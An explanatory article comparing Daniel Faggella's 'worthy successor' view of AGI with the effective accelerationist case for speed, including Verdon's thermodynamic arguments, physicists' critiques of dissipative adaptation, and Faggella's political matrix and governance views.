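# Daniel Faggella's disagreements with effective accelerationists

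## Who the two sides are and what they agree on

Daniel Faggella is an AI market researcher and podcast host who thinks that a good enough machine should one day take over from humans in steering the future. He also thinks it reckless to race towards such machines without knowing whether they would be conscious or add anything of value. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wants the world to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Its best-known writers, like Faggella, expect minds greater than human to inherit the future, but they do not share his worry about speed.

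The machine at issue is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking. In *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia notes that the companies building AGI have never agreed on a definition, and quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers only performance, so a system could meet it with or without any experience of its own, which troubles Faggella. A posthuman mind is one that comes after humanity and is no longer human in body or in ability. The term covers both people who have changed themselves past recognition and machines that were never people, and writers on both sides sometimes leave it unclear which they mean.

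### Daniel Faggella

Faggella founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a firm that studies how businesses use AI. The company's profile, *Daniel Faggella*, lists presentations to the World Bank, the United Nations and INTERPOL, including one at UN headquarters on deepfakes and the security risks of AI. A Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A.*, also lists his membership in the AI Futures group at OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy arm. Both pages are promotional, and both call him an "unbiased voice" on AI in industry, a description that fits his market research better than his advocacy.

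Faggella has a second outlet for the advocacy, a podcast called *The Trajectory*. He presents it as hard questions about "what's after man" for leaders in technology, policy and research. The notes to one episode, *Martin Rees*, list the show's standing questions: who holds power in AGI and what their incentives are, what kind of posthuman future people are moving towards or ought to be, and what to do about it. The episode's title sums up the position of Rees, an astronomer, as "If they're conscious, we should step aside". Faggella also cares whether they are conscious.

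The interviews with Rees and others form Faggella's series Worthy Successor, which has at least thirty episodes. Its guests do not all share his expectations. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, called today's AI a "deep fake of intelligence" on the show. Faggella runs another series on AI governance, where Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued for new forms of global coordination. Faggella has made twelve episodes about governance, which suggests he does not think steering AI's development is hopeless.

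The first series is named after Faggella's essay "A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI". He defines a worthy successor as an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should want it to steer the future.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism" and invited others to join. In *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova (2024) collected the first replies, which ranged from approval to bafflement. Several people asked, with an expletive, what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

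Burja was referring to an older idea from the British philosopher Nick Land, who had long described capitalism as a force that remakes society by itself and that people might intensify but could not control. The e/acc founders drew on Land's accelerationism and took the "effective" in their name from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. E/acc began largely as a revolt against effective altruists, many of whom fear that AGI could cause human extinction and want its builders to be cautious.

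Four pseudonymous writers signed the newsletter that launched the idea, and two of them, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, became its public voices. The following March they debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen, which billed them as the movement's anonymous founders in *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since co-founded Extropic, a company that designs computer hardware for AI. Verdon still posts as Jezos, often in a prophetic style. Reason magazine's interview with him, *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), opens with one of his boasts to rival AI builders: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." The joke draws on an argument that physics itself favours the growth of intelligence.

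Verdon and his movement attracted money and fame early. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created the first widely used web browsers, called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Tan and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan invested in Verdon's company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once told Verdon on social media that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman's remark is banter and commits him to very little. Tan's investment is better evidence of support, though he could equally have invested because he likes efficient computers.

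### What they share

Verdon explained the movement's thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a list of points on the Jezos newsletter. E/acc, he wrote, "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is what a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. Most of the energy that a civilisation could use lies outside the solar system, and he argued that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move into non-biological bodies to spread that far. He also argued that humans would not exist if every species in their ancestry had feared its own offshoots. He expected later generations to see attachment to the human form much as people now see the belief that the sun circles the earth, and he called the wish to hold humanity in its present state a "recipe for catastrophic failure".

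Faggella reaches much the same view through ethics. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Samuel attended. He said people could ask questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", meaning the 23 pairs in a human cell, or they could ask cosmic questions. Much of his thinking rests on the image of a flame and a torch. The flame is consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, which he said may be the rarest thing in the universe. Humanity is the torch that carries it now, and perhaps not the best one possible. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine, Faggella asked, shouldn't people let it?

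Verdon's metaphor of light and Faggella's metaphor of a flame express nearly the same idea. In both, what matters can outlive humanity, and a future in which human beings stay as they are forever would be a failure of ambition. A small difference in wording becomes more important later. Verdon joins consciousness and intelligence with a slash, as if anything intelligent would also be conscious. Faggella's flame consists only of consciousness and value, so a machine could be brilliant without carrying it.

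The symposium also gives some idea of who listens to Faggella, since Samuel found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the guests, along with staff of think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, defended the usual view that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Over drinks on a hotel balcony afterwards, a biologist proposed merging people with AI and then letting the AI direct its own evolution, accepting that only some people would survive the change. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if nobody survived, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing. Both spoke under a promise of anonymity to Samuel, who openly finds the outlook alarming.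 Their remarks show that such views exist inside AI companies, but they are poor evidence of how common the views are there and no evidence of what Faggella himself would accept.

### A shared label, and its limits

Samuel classes both Faggella's circle and e/acc as AI successionists, people who believe AI should succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. By Samuel's account, the idea has been gaining ground for a decade. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over, and starting in 2022, e/acc brought the same vision to a larger audience.

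The label fairly describes the long-term future that Verdon and Faggella envision, as the passages from them show, but it fits less well in the details. Samuel's successionists would hand over the world even if humans went extinct, and they think it wrong to align AI with human values. Faggella's worthy successor has to meet a standard before anyone hands it anything. Samuel also describes e/acc as wanting advanced AI quickly "even at the expense of humanity". Verdon's notes contain no such trade-off, though a reader might reasonably suspect one because the notes give the human species no special claim to survive.

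Other people have treated the label "successionist" as an open question. In *AI After Us*, a conversation with Faggella recorded in January 2026, the writer Robert Wright gave one segment to whether Faggella was a successionist, another to succession scenarios worth avoiding, and a later one to comparing successionism with accelerationism. He evidently considered successionism and accelerationism different things.

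Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of Silicon Valley's ideologies, objects to the word for a different reason. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the term draws attention to people who want to build new machines to displace us, "like an invasive species", and away from the larger number who hope to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies or copying their minds into computers. Torres expects ordinary people to disappear in either case, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources.

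E/acc is harder to place in Torres's distinction than it looks. Verdon contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, the project of upgrading human beings with technology, and calls it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path. But he also talks of moving the light of consciousness to a new substrate, which would include uploaded people as well as new machines. Torres's distinction is real, but Faggella's disagreement with Verdon is separate from it, since someone who wants either kind of posthuman could still want to get there slowly.

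### Not one movement

Verdon wrote in the *Notes* that only "parts of e/acc" consider themselves post-humanists, and he gave himself as the example. His critics tend to overlook this qualification.

The other followers of e/acc were a mixed group. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recalls startup founders selling business software, far-right personalities who enjoyed the attention, and well-known venture capitalists, "all espousing the same ideas". The essay describes their common thread as rebellion against government and the status quo, which has little to do with a theory of cosmic evolution. Asparouhova describes e/acc as a call for more ideas, growth, competition and action, driven partly by a belief that America had stopped valuing technological progress. She connects it with technology workers who were starting to organise and back political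 campaigns. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023, which many readers take for an e/acc text, looks forward to a human population of 50 billion and the settlement of other planets.

Many e/acc supporters want cheap energy, fast growth and light regulation because people would live better, and have no wish for a posthuman future. People could join by adding a few characters to their profile, so a profile is weak evidence that its owner accepted Verdon's physics or had even read it. A reader who commented under the LessWrong essay thought that the physics was the most substantial part of e/acc and that most followers didn't understand it. Faggella, like Verdon and those who think like him, looks ahead to a posthuman future. He has less in common with the growth-first supporters, who would probably find an argument about what should succeed humanity irrelevant.

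### Where e/acc stands in 2026

The LessWrong essayist calls e/acc "for the most part, dead" and says Twitter and the popular technology podcasts hardly mention it any more because AI became normal. In the essayist's account, belief in the technology had set accelerationists apart until everyone agreed that AI mattered, and the public had also soured on AI over jobs and a stream of mediocre products. The commenter under the essay gave a more flattering explanation, that e/acc had wanted a technology industry free to build without regulation, had largely got it, and had nothing left to demand.

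By contrast, Longview introduces "a rising movement" in *The Accelerationists*, part of its podcast series The Last Invention, and interviews Verdon alongside Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Longview has good reason to make the movement sound lively in its programme notes, and an essayist writing the movement's obituary has reason to call it dead. Neither gives any figures.

The name does seem to have faded, but its founder, Verdon, still argues for acceleration. He appears as Beff Jezos in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a long Manifold interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, recorded with the makers of the documentary *Machine God*. The interview includes segments on "Accelerate or Die" and on proposals to pause AI. Verdon has also debated Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose rival programme, d/acc, would speed up defensive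 and decentralising technologies first.

Faggella disputes that argument. He thinks it is reckless to race to AGI without knowing whether it would be conscious or would add to what is valuable. Verdon and the e/acc writers closest to him think that physics and competition favour minds with these qualities anyway, and that attempts to steer their arrival will fail.

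## The effective accelerationist case for speed

Verdon described his *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as "quickly put together", but the points form a connected argument that starts with energy and heat and ends with a duty to speed up AI. The notes also argue that governments cannot steer technology well, an argument that relies much less on physics.

### From energy to markets

The argument begins with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the energy stored in a charged battery. Verdon holds that matter with a steady supply of free energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of it and turn it into entropy, which here means roughly energy spread out as useless heat. The physicist Jeremy England proposed a tendency of this kind, which he called dissipative adaptation, and Verdon credits it with the origin of life.

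Many copies of an energy-burning structure burn more energy than one, so on this view matter that copies itself well has an advantage, and evolution by natural selection is a special case of the same principle. The view treats intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. A line of bacteria may need many generations to adjust to a new food, while an animal that notices patterns can find the food in an afternoon. Verdon then posits, without a derivation, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. He calls this "a simple phase transition", borrowing the physics term for changes such as water freezing.

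Verdon places what he calls meta-organisms, such as companies and states, a level above single minds. They compete for resources, and a market moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Civilisation keeps rearranging itself around whatever new energy or usefulness these meta-organisms find. He therefore counts capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea he credits to Nick Land.

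If all this is right, AGI is the next step in a process that has been running since the first cells. Smarter systems will win resources because they are better at finding them, and people can only help the process or delay it. Verdon wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". Much of the appeal is that one principle covers bacteria, brains and stock exchanges. Anyone who wants to halt the process has to explain why it was welcome until it produced humans and unwelcome afterwards.

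### The Crooks theorem

Verdon writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, and he traces this to the work of Chris Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks in the late 1990s. The exponential comes from a theorem of 1999. To illustrate it, Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, described a gas in a cylinder whose walls keep it in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature. The piston moves in at a steady rate and compresses the gas. In the reverse process, the gas starts out compressed and the piston moves back out at the same rate. Molecules move at random, so the work comes out slightly different on each run, and the theorem relates the chances:

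P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

- P_F(W) is the probability that the forward process, here the compression, takes an amount of work W.
- P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse process takes −W, meaning that the expanding gas gives back the amount W.
- ΔF is the free energy of the gas at rest after the compression minus its free energy at rest before. On average, no compression can take less work than this.
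- T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Together, kT is about the energy of one molecule's random motion.

W − ΔF is therefore the work a run wastes as heat. If it is 5kT, the ratio is e^5, or about 148, so a compression that takes work W is about 148 times as likely as an expansion that returns W. At 50kT the ratio is about 5 × 10^21, and for anything as large as an egg it is so big that nobody ever sees the process run backwards.

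The theorem holds no matter how violently the piston moves, which makes it useful for studying living things, since they are never in thermodynamic equilibrium. *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which researchers used optical tweezers to unfold and refold a single RNA molecule, and the measurements agreed with the theorem.

But the ratio compares a change with the same change in reverse. If the cylinder could also leak or burst, no one could use the theorem to work out which of the three was most likely. The theorem doesn't imply an exponential preference for energy-hungry futures over others.

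### What England added

England's contribution was a way to compare different futures. In the paper that Verdon's notes cite, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered matter that starts in state I while an outside force drives it, and that could end up in state II or state III. They wrote a relation like Crooks's for each outcome and divided one by the other. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives

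ln[P(II) / P(III)] = Δ ln Ω + ln(R_II / R_III) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where Δ means the value for II minus the value for III.

- Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome. A state that can come about in more ways is more likely.
- R is the chance that the matter goes back to where it started in the same amount of time. Oddly, a higher chance of going back makes an outcome more likely, because low barriers make travel easier in both directions.
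- Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, in units of kT.
- Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one path to another.

England's hypothesis is that when the first two terms are equal, so that a vast number of outcomes are equally roomy and equally easy to reach, the likely ones should be those that reliably absorbed and gave off an unusual amount of energy as they formed. Marsh (2022) explains the mechanism in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*. Energy from outside can push a structure over a barrier that it would hardly ever cross by random jostling. Once that energy has dissipated as heat, the structure cannot use it to get back. These changes accumulate, and the result looks fitted to its surroundings.

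The condition that the other terms are equal matters because a difference in them can outweigh the heat. If II gives off 5kT more heat than III, the heat term favours II by a factor of 148. But if high barriers also make R a thousand times smaller for II, and the remaining terms are equal, III is favoured by almost seven to one.

### What physicists have said of the hypothesis

The first computer tests went fairly well for England. In 2017, Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* described a simulation by England and Jordan Horowitz in which 25 chemicals reacted and only special combinations could use the energy available in their environment. Random starting mixtures reached rare states of extreme energy use four times as often as expected. Michael Lässig, a statistical physicist, called the study pioneering but also a case study of one set of rules in a small system.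 Later theoretical work has extended the idea, and *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found the predicted link between absorbed work and the favoured state in a very simple quantum system. Physicists still treat the idea as unproven in general, and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) introduces it as the "dissipative adaptation hypothesis".

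Marsh calls it "still somewhat controversial" because nobody has clearly tied the equations to real physical systems. He also reports a referee's point that a path can be much more likely than its reverse without being more likely than a different path from the same start. England's simulations with Tal Kachman and Jeremy Owen had mixed results. In one, the simulated particles got better at absorbing energy over time. In another, Marsh notes, the system absorbed a lot of energy on the way to its final states, but those states were worse at absorbing it than earlier ones. England has acknowledged in print that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", in a passage a reader quotes under the LessWrong essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

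Scientists have also questioned how much England's account explains about life. Sara Walker, who studies the origin of life, told Quanta Magazine that it was "necessary but not sufficient", since Jupiter's Great Red Spot also maintains itself by dissipating energy but does nothing with information. Jeremy Gunawardena, a systems biologist, thought the crucial step was the arrival of things whose properties affect how fast they reproduce. Eugene Shakhnovich, who had supervised England as an undergraduate, dismissed any link to biology as "pure and shameless speculations". England said he was not claiming to know where life came from.

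Burning more energy also does not always make a living system work better. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modelled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, at fuel concentrations from 1 to 10 millimolar. Its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell, while the energy it wasted kept rising. They found similar patterns in models of a daily body clock and of how senses adjust to a stimulus. These models concern how well a process works rather than how likely it is to arise, so they do not refute England's hypothesis, but they are evidence against Verdon's remark that faster consumption of free energy is "more optimal".

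### What Verdon adds to England

England wrote about driven matter in contact with a heat bath, other things being equal. Verdon leaves out that qualification and applies the result to the universe. He also adds intelligence, consciousness and capitalism, none of which appears in the equations.

The LessWrong essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* disputes this version. It finds no mistake in England's derivation but objects to how e/acc uses it. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it, so England's conditions do not hold for the universe as a whole. They do hold for the Earth, but sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare rock. Mercury has no life, though it takes in roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth, so the difference must lie in the chemistry, which is described by terms that Verdon ignores and that nobody can calculate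 for a planet. If producing entropy were the test, black holes would beat everything alive, because throwing a dish of nutrients into one would create far more entropy than any number of bacteria could by feeding on it.

One reader of the essay objected that a tree probably does dissipate sunlight better than bare soil. Another argued that the essayist had picked systems in which life makes little difference, when the hypothesis only requires that it make a difference in some smaller systems. That is a fair defence of England's hypothesis, but Verdon's argument requires the tendency to hold up to the scale of interstellar civilisations.

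### Verdon's later versions

Verdon and his allies still draw on physics. Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discussed e/acc's "thermodynamic roots" in the podcast conversation *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. But by his 2026 Manifold interview, Verdon had reframed the argument to start from persistence. Every system, he said, tries to go on existing, and it has to get smarter to predict an increasingly complex world and avoid nasty surprises. He considers pleasure and pain only noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to last, so he would rather measure progress by the free energy that a civilisation captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. His measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command.

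This version accounts better for the black holes, since energy that falls into one sustains nobody. But bacteria have persisted for more than three billion years without developing intelligence, so a drive to persist cannot be enough to produce it.

Verdon now draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes living things as acting to keep surprise low. In Friston's theory, organisms minimise "free energy", a measure of the mismatch between their model of the world and what they sense. Verdon uses the same term to mean fuel, which organisms want as much of as they can get. He said that keeping surprise low is "correlated with" capturing more fuel, but he would have to show why. Verdon said he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and hoped to set out his ideas in peer-reviewed papers.

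He has softened his position on machine consciousness, which is relevant to Faggella's disagreements. The notes say that more scale will bring consciousness, and they dismiss the worry about unconscious superintelligence, arguing that selection favours conscious minds. In the interview he said only that whether machines are conscious would soon be "a serious debate".

He also said that progress is "inevitable" and that nobody has the power to stop it. That is hard to reconcile with his warning that people who fear AI could bring about a worldwide tyranny that stifles progress, or with his urging listeners to believe that the world is far more steerable than they think. Perhaps he means that the outcome is fixed but people can affect how they get there, since he said they can at least avoid causing needless suffering along the way. But in one of his own examples, an asteroid wipes out a civilisation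 while it is dawdling, so it never reaches that outcome.

### The case against central control

The other half of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is about variety. Verdon cites a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher as showing that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher's narrower claim is that the rate at which natural selection raises a population's average fitness, at a given moment, equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation that offspring reliably inherit. The theorem covers only the change that selection causes, so average fitness can still fall if mutations do harm or the environment gets worse.

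A simple example shows why Verdon likes the idea. If two equally large groups of firms grow at 1% and 3% a year, and each firm's habits stay the same, average growth starts at 2% and rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster group becomes a larger share of the whole. If the groups grow at 0% and 4%, the average also starts at 2% but rises four times as fast. If every firm grows at exactly 2%, selection doesn't change the average. Firms do change their habits and copy one another, so this is an analogy, though a reasonable one. It shows how quickly selection works, but not whether the fastest-growing firms are the ones people would want.

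Verdon objects that planners see too little. They use simple models of chaotic systems, where small errors grow, and their information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy. He argues that total surveillance would not solve this, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human can read. They also reduce variety to make their job manageable, and then a more adaptable rival overtakes them. A hierarchy is also fragile, because whoever corrupts the top controls everything below it.

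In the Manifold interview he made this argument in more political terms, saying that stopping AI everywhere would take something like a world government with power over "every ounce of compute", and that a body with that much power would attract the people least fit to hold it. He thinks the greatest danger in AI is a wide gap in capability between one company or country and the rest, so he wants open-source models and several competing laboratories. He also expects any pause agreed between the United States and China to fail because both would cheat.

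Hsu, the interviewer, objected that cautious people would accept plenty of variety if they could eliminate the small chance of a disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that breakthroughs come from the extremes, so nobody can remove the bad extremes and keep the good ones. But societies ban particular experiments, such as human trials without consent, and still get new medicines. Verdon's answer is stronger where nobody can tell in advance which experiments are dangerous. However, deep uncertainty about complex systems should also make him less sure that things "tend towards progress", as he put it.

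He said he used to want "just pure decentralization" but now thinks a balance is important. Because little information reaches those at the top, he said, they should impose only a few simple controls, much as the Federal Reserve makes one choice that everyone else adjusts to. He could imagine some regulation of AI along those lines, but he prefers none until people understand how the technology works.

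### The case without the physics

Supporters could give up every claim about thermodynamics and keep most of the case for speed. Variety helps selection in any population that passes on its traits. Planners lack information whether or not the universe has a direction, and concentrated power attracts people who want it. Supporters could still argue that if one country slows down and another does not, the second may end up setting the terms. Verdon's case for the benefits doesn't depend on thermodynamics either. He reasons that discoveries arrive at random to minds working on a problem, so more minds working in parallel means more discoveries, with fusion power and longer lives among the benefits.

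Without Verdon's argument from physics, effective accelerationists would lose their assurance about how things turn out. They would still have arguments for competition and freedom to build, which is all that many of them ever wanted. But those arguments give no reason to expect that the winners of the competition will be conscious, or to think that people have a duty to help them win. Verdon relied on physics for both claims, and whether any fact of physics could create a duty is a separate question.

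## Faggella's case against racing, and the replies to it

Faggella can accept most of what Verdon says about competition and still object to racing. Even if selection favours the minds that capture the most energy, he would ask whether the winner feels anything and whether it would create anything of value. "I don't believe that a worthy successor will come automatically," he told the technology podcaster Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview from soon after a 2024 conference in Panama. He rejected the idea that developers could "take the first thing that smells like strong AI", run it on a vast number of chips and get a machine that fills the galaxy with value.

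### What a successor has to carry

The flame in Faggella's image is consciousness and value, so he can treat whatever carries it as replaceable without treating every replacement as an improvement. In his view, neither humans nor the first machine to outperform them has a permanent claim on the future. He is not always careful with the metaphor. Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that Faggella spoke on a TechTarget podcast of "keeping the torch of life alive". By this he meant an intelligence that could populate galaxies or perhaps "escape into other dimensions".

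Faggella uses the word potentia, taken from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, for what he thinks ought to grow. Spinoza thought that each thing strives to keep existing, and that joy is the passage to a greater power of acting. Faggella means the powers by which a living thing persists and grows, and he told Koetsier he would love to be part of potentia's "blossoming" into the universe. Experience seems to be one of these powers, since he listed qualia, the felt qualities of experience, alongside speed and creativity among the ways a planet-sized computer might outclass a person.

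Potentia resembles the drive to persist that Verdon describes in his later version of e/acc. But Verdon treats pleasure and pain only as signals, while Faggella sees experience as much of the reason to want anything to last.

Faggella argues for going beyond humanity by extrapolating from evolution. People came from fish with legs, the fish from single cells, and the cells from what he calls "wiggling amino acids". A person's experience is far richer than an amino acid's, so there is presumably as much richness again above the human level, and it would be a pity to stop here. This is a reasonable argument that better experiences are possible, but it is weaker as a forecast, because every creature in the sequence that feels anything has a body made of living cells. Amino acids presumably feel nothing, so experience must have begun at some later stage, and nobody knows what made it begin. A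 machine built differently might be more capable than any animal and have no experience.

One of Faggella's own definitions blurs this point. Sutner quotes him describing a worthy successor as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". An accelerationist could take "subsequently" to mean that moral value follows from capability. The quickest way to build a more capable machine would then also be the quickest way to build a more valuable one, and there would be little reason to wait. Faggella evidently doesn't believe this, given what he told Koetsier. He may mean that a mind must be highly capable before it can have great moral value, in which case a highly capable mind could still have hardly any. The definition would be clearer if it listed moral value as a separate test.

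### Why the standard calls for caution

A successor could fail Faggella's standard in two main ways. It could be a zombie intelligence, a highly capable mind with no experiences. Such a machine might cure diseases, settle other planets and write good poetry, but once the last humans and animals had gone, none of it would be good or bad for anyone. Or the successor could have experiences but stop creating new value. For example, it might reach one pleasant state, find no reason to leave it, and spend the next billion years defending itself against interruption.

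Both machines could do very well on the e/acc measures. A zombie could capture as much energy as a conscious mind, and the contented machine could outlast everything around it. Faggella therefore cannot rely on competition to select worthy machines, because it would favor energy capture and survival instead.

He also expects humanity to get only one attempt. Sutner reports his view that humanity would "fade out" fairly soon after AGI arrived, without much control over how. He told Koetsier that people do not let goldfinches or woodlice set policy on criminal law or sewer routes, and that a society that tried would be hard to run. Humans would be in roughly the same position relative to a far greater mind. If they then discovered that it felt nothing, they could not reverse the decision, so they have to settle whether it can feel beforehand, when they know least about it.

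Some rough arithmetic, which is not Faggella's, shows how much the permanence matters. Suppose a worthy successor could keep the flame alight for a billion years. A fifty-year delay would lose one twenty-millionth of that time. If the delay raised the chance of a worthy successor by a single percentage point, it would add ten million years on average, 200,000 times what it lost. This argument works only if the delay improves the odds. It might worsen them if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, or if a war or an asteroid ended civilisation in the meantime, as Verdon warns. A supporter of e/acc can therefore accept the value of the flame and still reject the delay, by denying that anyone would learn much from it.

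Faggella suggested to Koetsier that closer connections between brains and computers may be part of how AGI comes about, and that they could help ensure it is "in some degree conscious or sentient". Researchers could use implants to see in more detail what neurons do when a person is in pain or tasting coffee, but they would still have to work out whether a chip doing something similar would feel anything.

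Faggella does not urge caution in order to keep humanity in charge. He called the hope of merging with AI and living on among godlike minds "a sparkling and lovely vision", but doubted that a human mind would have anything to contribute. At best, he hopes the successor will be charitable. It might copy each person into a computer the size of a sugar cube and let them live through a trillion years of bliss, which might take six hours of ordinary time, before it found a better use for the hardware. The paid section of Wright's January 2026 interview ends with Faggella's "cosmic p(doom)". P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, and "cosmic" presumably extends the catastrophe from the human species to value anywhere.

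The goldfinch comparison also creates a problem for Faggella. If the successor's mind is as far above ours as ours is above a bird's, people may be no more able to judge its worth than a goldfinch is to judge a symphony. They could perhaps recognise some clear failures, such as a machine with no inner life, if they had a test for inner life, but they could hardly rank two posthuman minds by the richness of experiences they cannot imagine. Faggella's standard is therefore more useful for ruling out successors than for choosing one.

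### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella dislikes the habit of sorting everyone into accelerationists and doomers, which he told Koetsier produces "us versus them" instead of a discussion of reasons. In its place he offers a grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. The columns stand for the future a person wants:

- **Preservation** (1) means that nobody should create anything that comes close to going beyond humanity, whether by brain implants or by strong AI. Its supporters want firm international rules like those against human cloning.
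- **Progression** (2) allows enhanced brains and even strong AI, mostly as a tool for learning and for exploring the galaxy, with human identity and values still at the centre.
- **Ascension** (3) is the hope that intelligence will rise past humanity as humanity rose past the fish.

The rows stand for the means a person accepts. Under "controlled" (A), national and international bodies regulate the technology tightly. "Collaborative" (B) resembles the present world of treaties, the United Nations and policy bodies such as the OECD. "Open" (C) means no regulation at all, open-source software throughout, and freedom to build any kind of AI or brain interface. The interview with Koetsier supplies these positions:

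| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled** | Roman Yampolskiy, near the border with A2 | | |
| **B. Collaborative** | | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Faggella, after a while in B2 |
| **C. Open** | | | "Accelerationists", in Koetsier's usage |

Koetsier, not Faggella, put accelerationists in C3. He called Faggella "pretty out there" but not an accelerationist. Faggella did not dispute the label, and added that he was not trying to rush to B3 tomorrow either. C3 fits the indifference to biology and distrust of planners in Verdon's original notes. It fits many of his followers less well, since people who want cheap energy and a larger human population belong in C2. Verdon himself has moved slightly towards B by conceding that a few simple controls on AI might one day make sense.

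Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, shares much of Faggella's reasoning. By Faggella's account, Bengio thinks nobody can assume that the first product of an arms race will become a great flourishing of value. He would keep some core of human values and is open to a slow ascension eventually. Eight or nine years before the Koetsier interview, Bengio had dismissed the risk from AI in one of Faggella's polls. He later told Faggella he had done so because the systems he worked with every day were so stupid that he could not imagine them taking off, and because he resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity. Faggella meets the same resistance in business, where he knows people with doctorates in senior jobs who expect their children to be taking their own children to the family lake house in twenty years.

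Faggella and his friend Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, agree that racing is dangerous but value different things, so they disagree about what it endangers. Faggella reports that Yampolskiy gives no weight to posthuman value, however great, and cares instead about his own consciousness and the continuation of his family line. If researchers proved that a particular AI was conscious and endlessly creative, Faggella would have much less reason to hold it back, while Yampolskiy would have as much reason as before.

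The grid has no axis for speed, although speed is what divides Faggella from e/acc. Two people in B3 could differ by a century over when to build AGI, and a government in row A could run a crash programme while tightly controlling everyone else. Faggella makes up for this by changing his position over time. He would stay in B2 while people learn more, then move to B3. He also insists that the positions are aids to conversation and that nobody should adopt one for life.

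### The governance Faggella favours

Faggella told Koetsier that reaching a worthy successor without an arms race will take "some coordination and forethought." He did not explain how countries would check on one another. He named authoritarianism as the risk of row A, though he thinks strict control can avoid it.

"Potentia and Potestas: Achieving The Goldilocks Zone of AGI Governance" is Faggella's essay on the subject, and he recommends it in the notes to The Trajectory's *Benjamin Bratton* episode. In Spinoza's Latin, potestas is authority over others, while potentia is a thing's own power to act. A Goldilocks zone is the band around a star that is neither too hot nor too cold for liquid water. The title thus suggests enough authority to restrain a race but not enough to stifle the growth he wants. Sutner's summary of Faggella's view of regulation, that there should be "the right amount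 of it", fits this reading but is similarly general.

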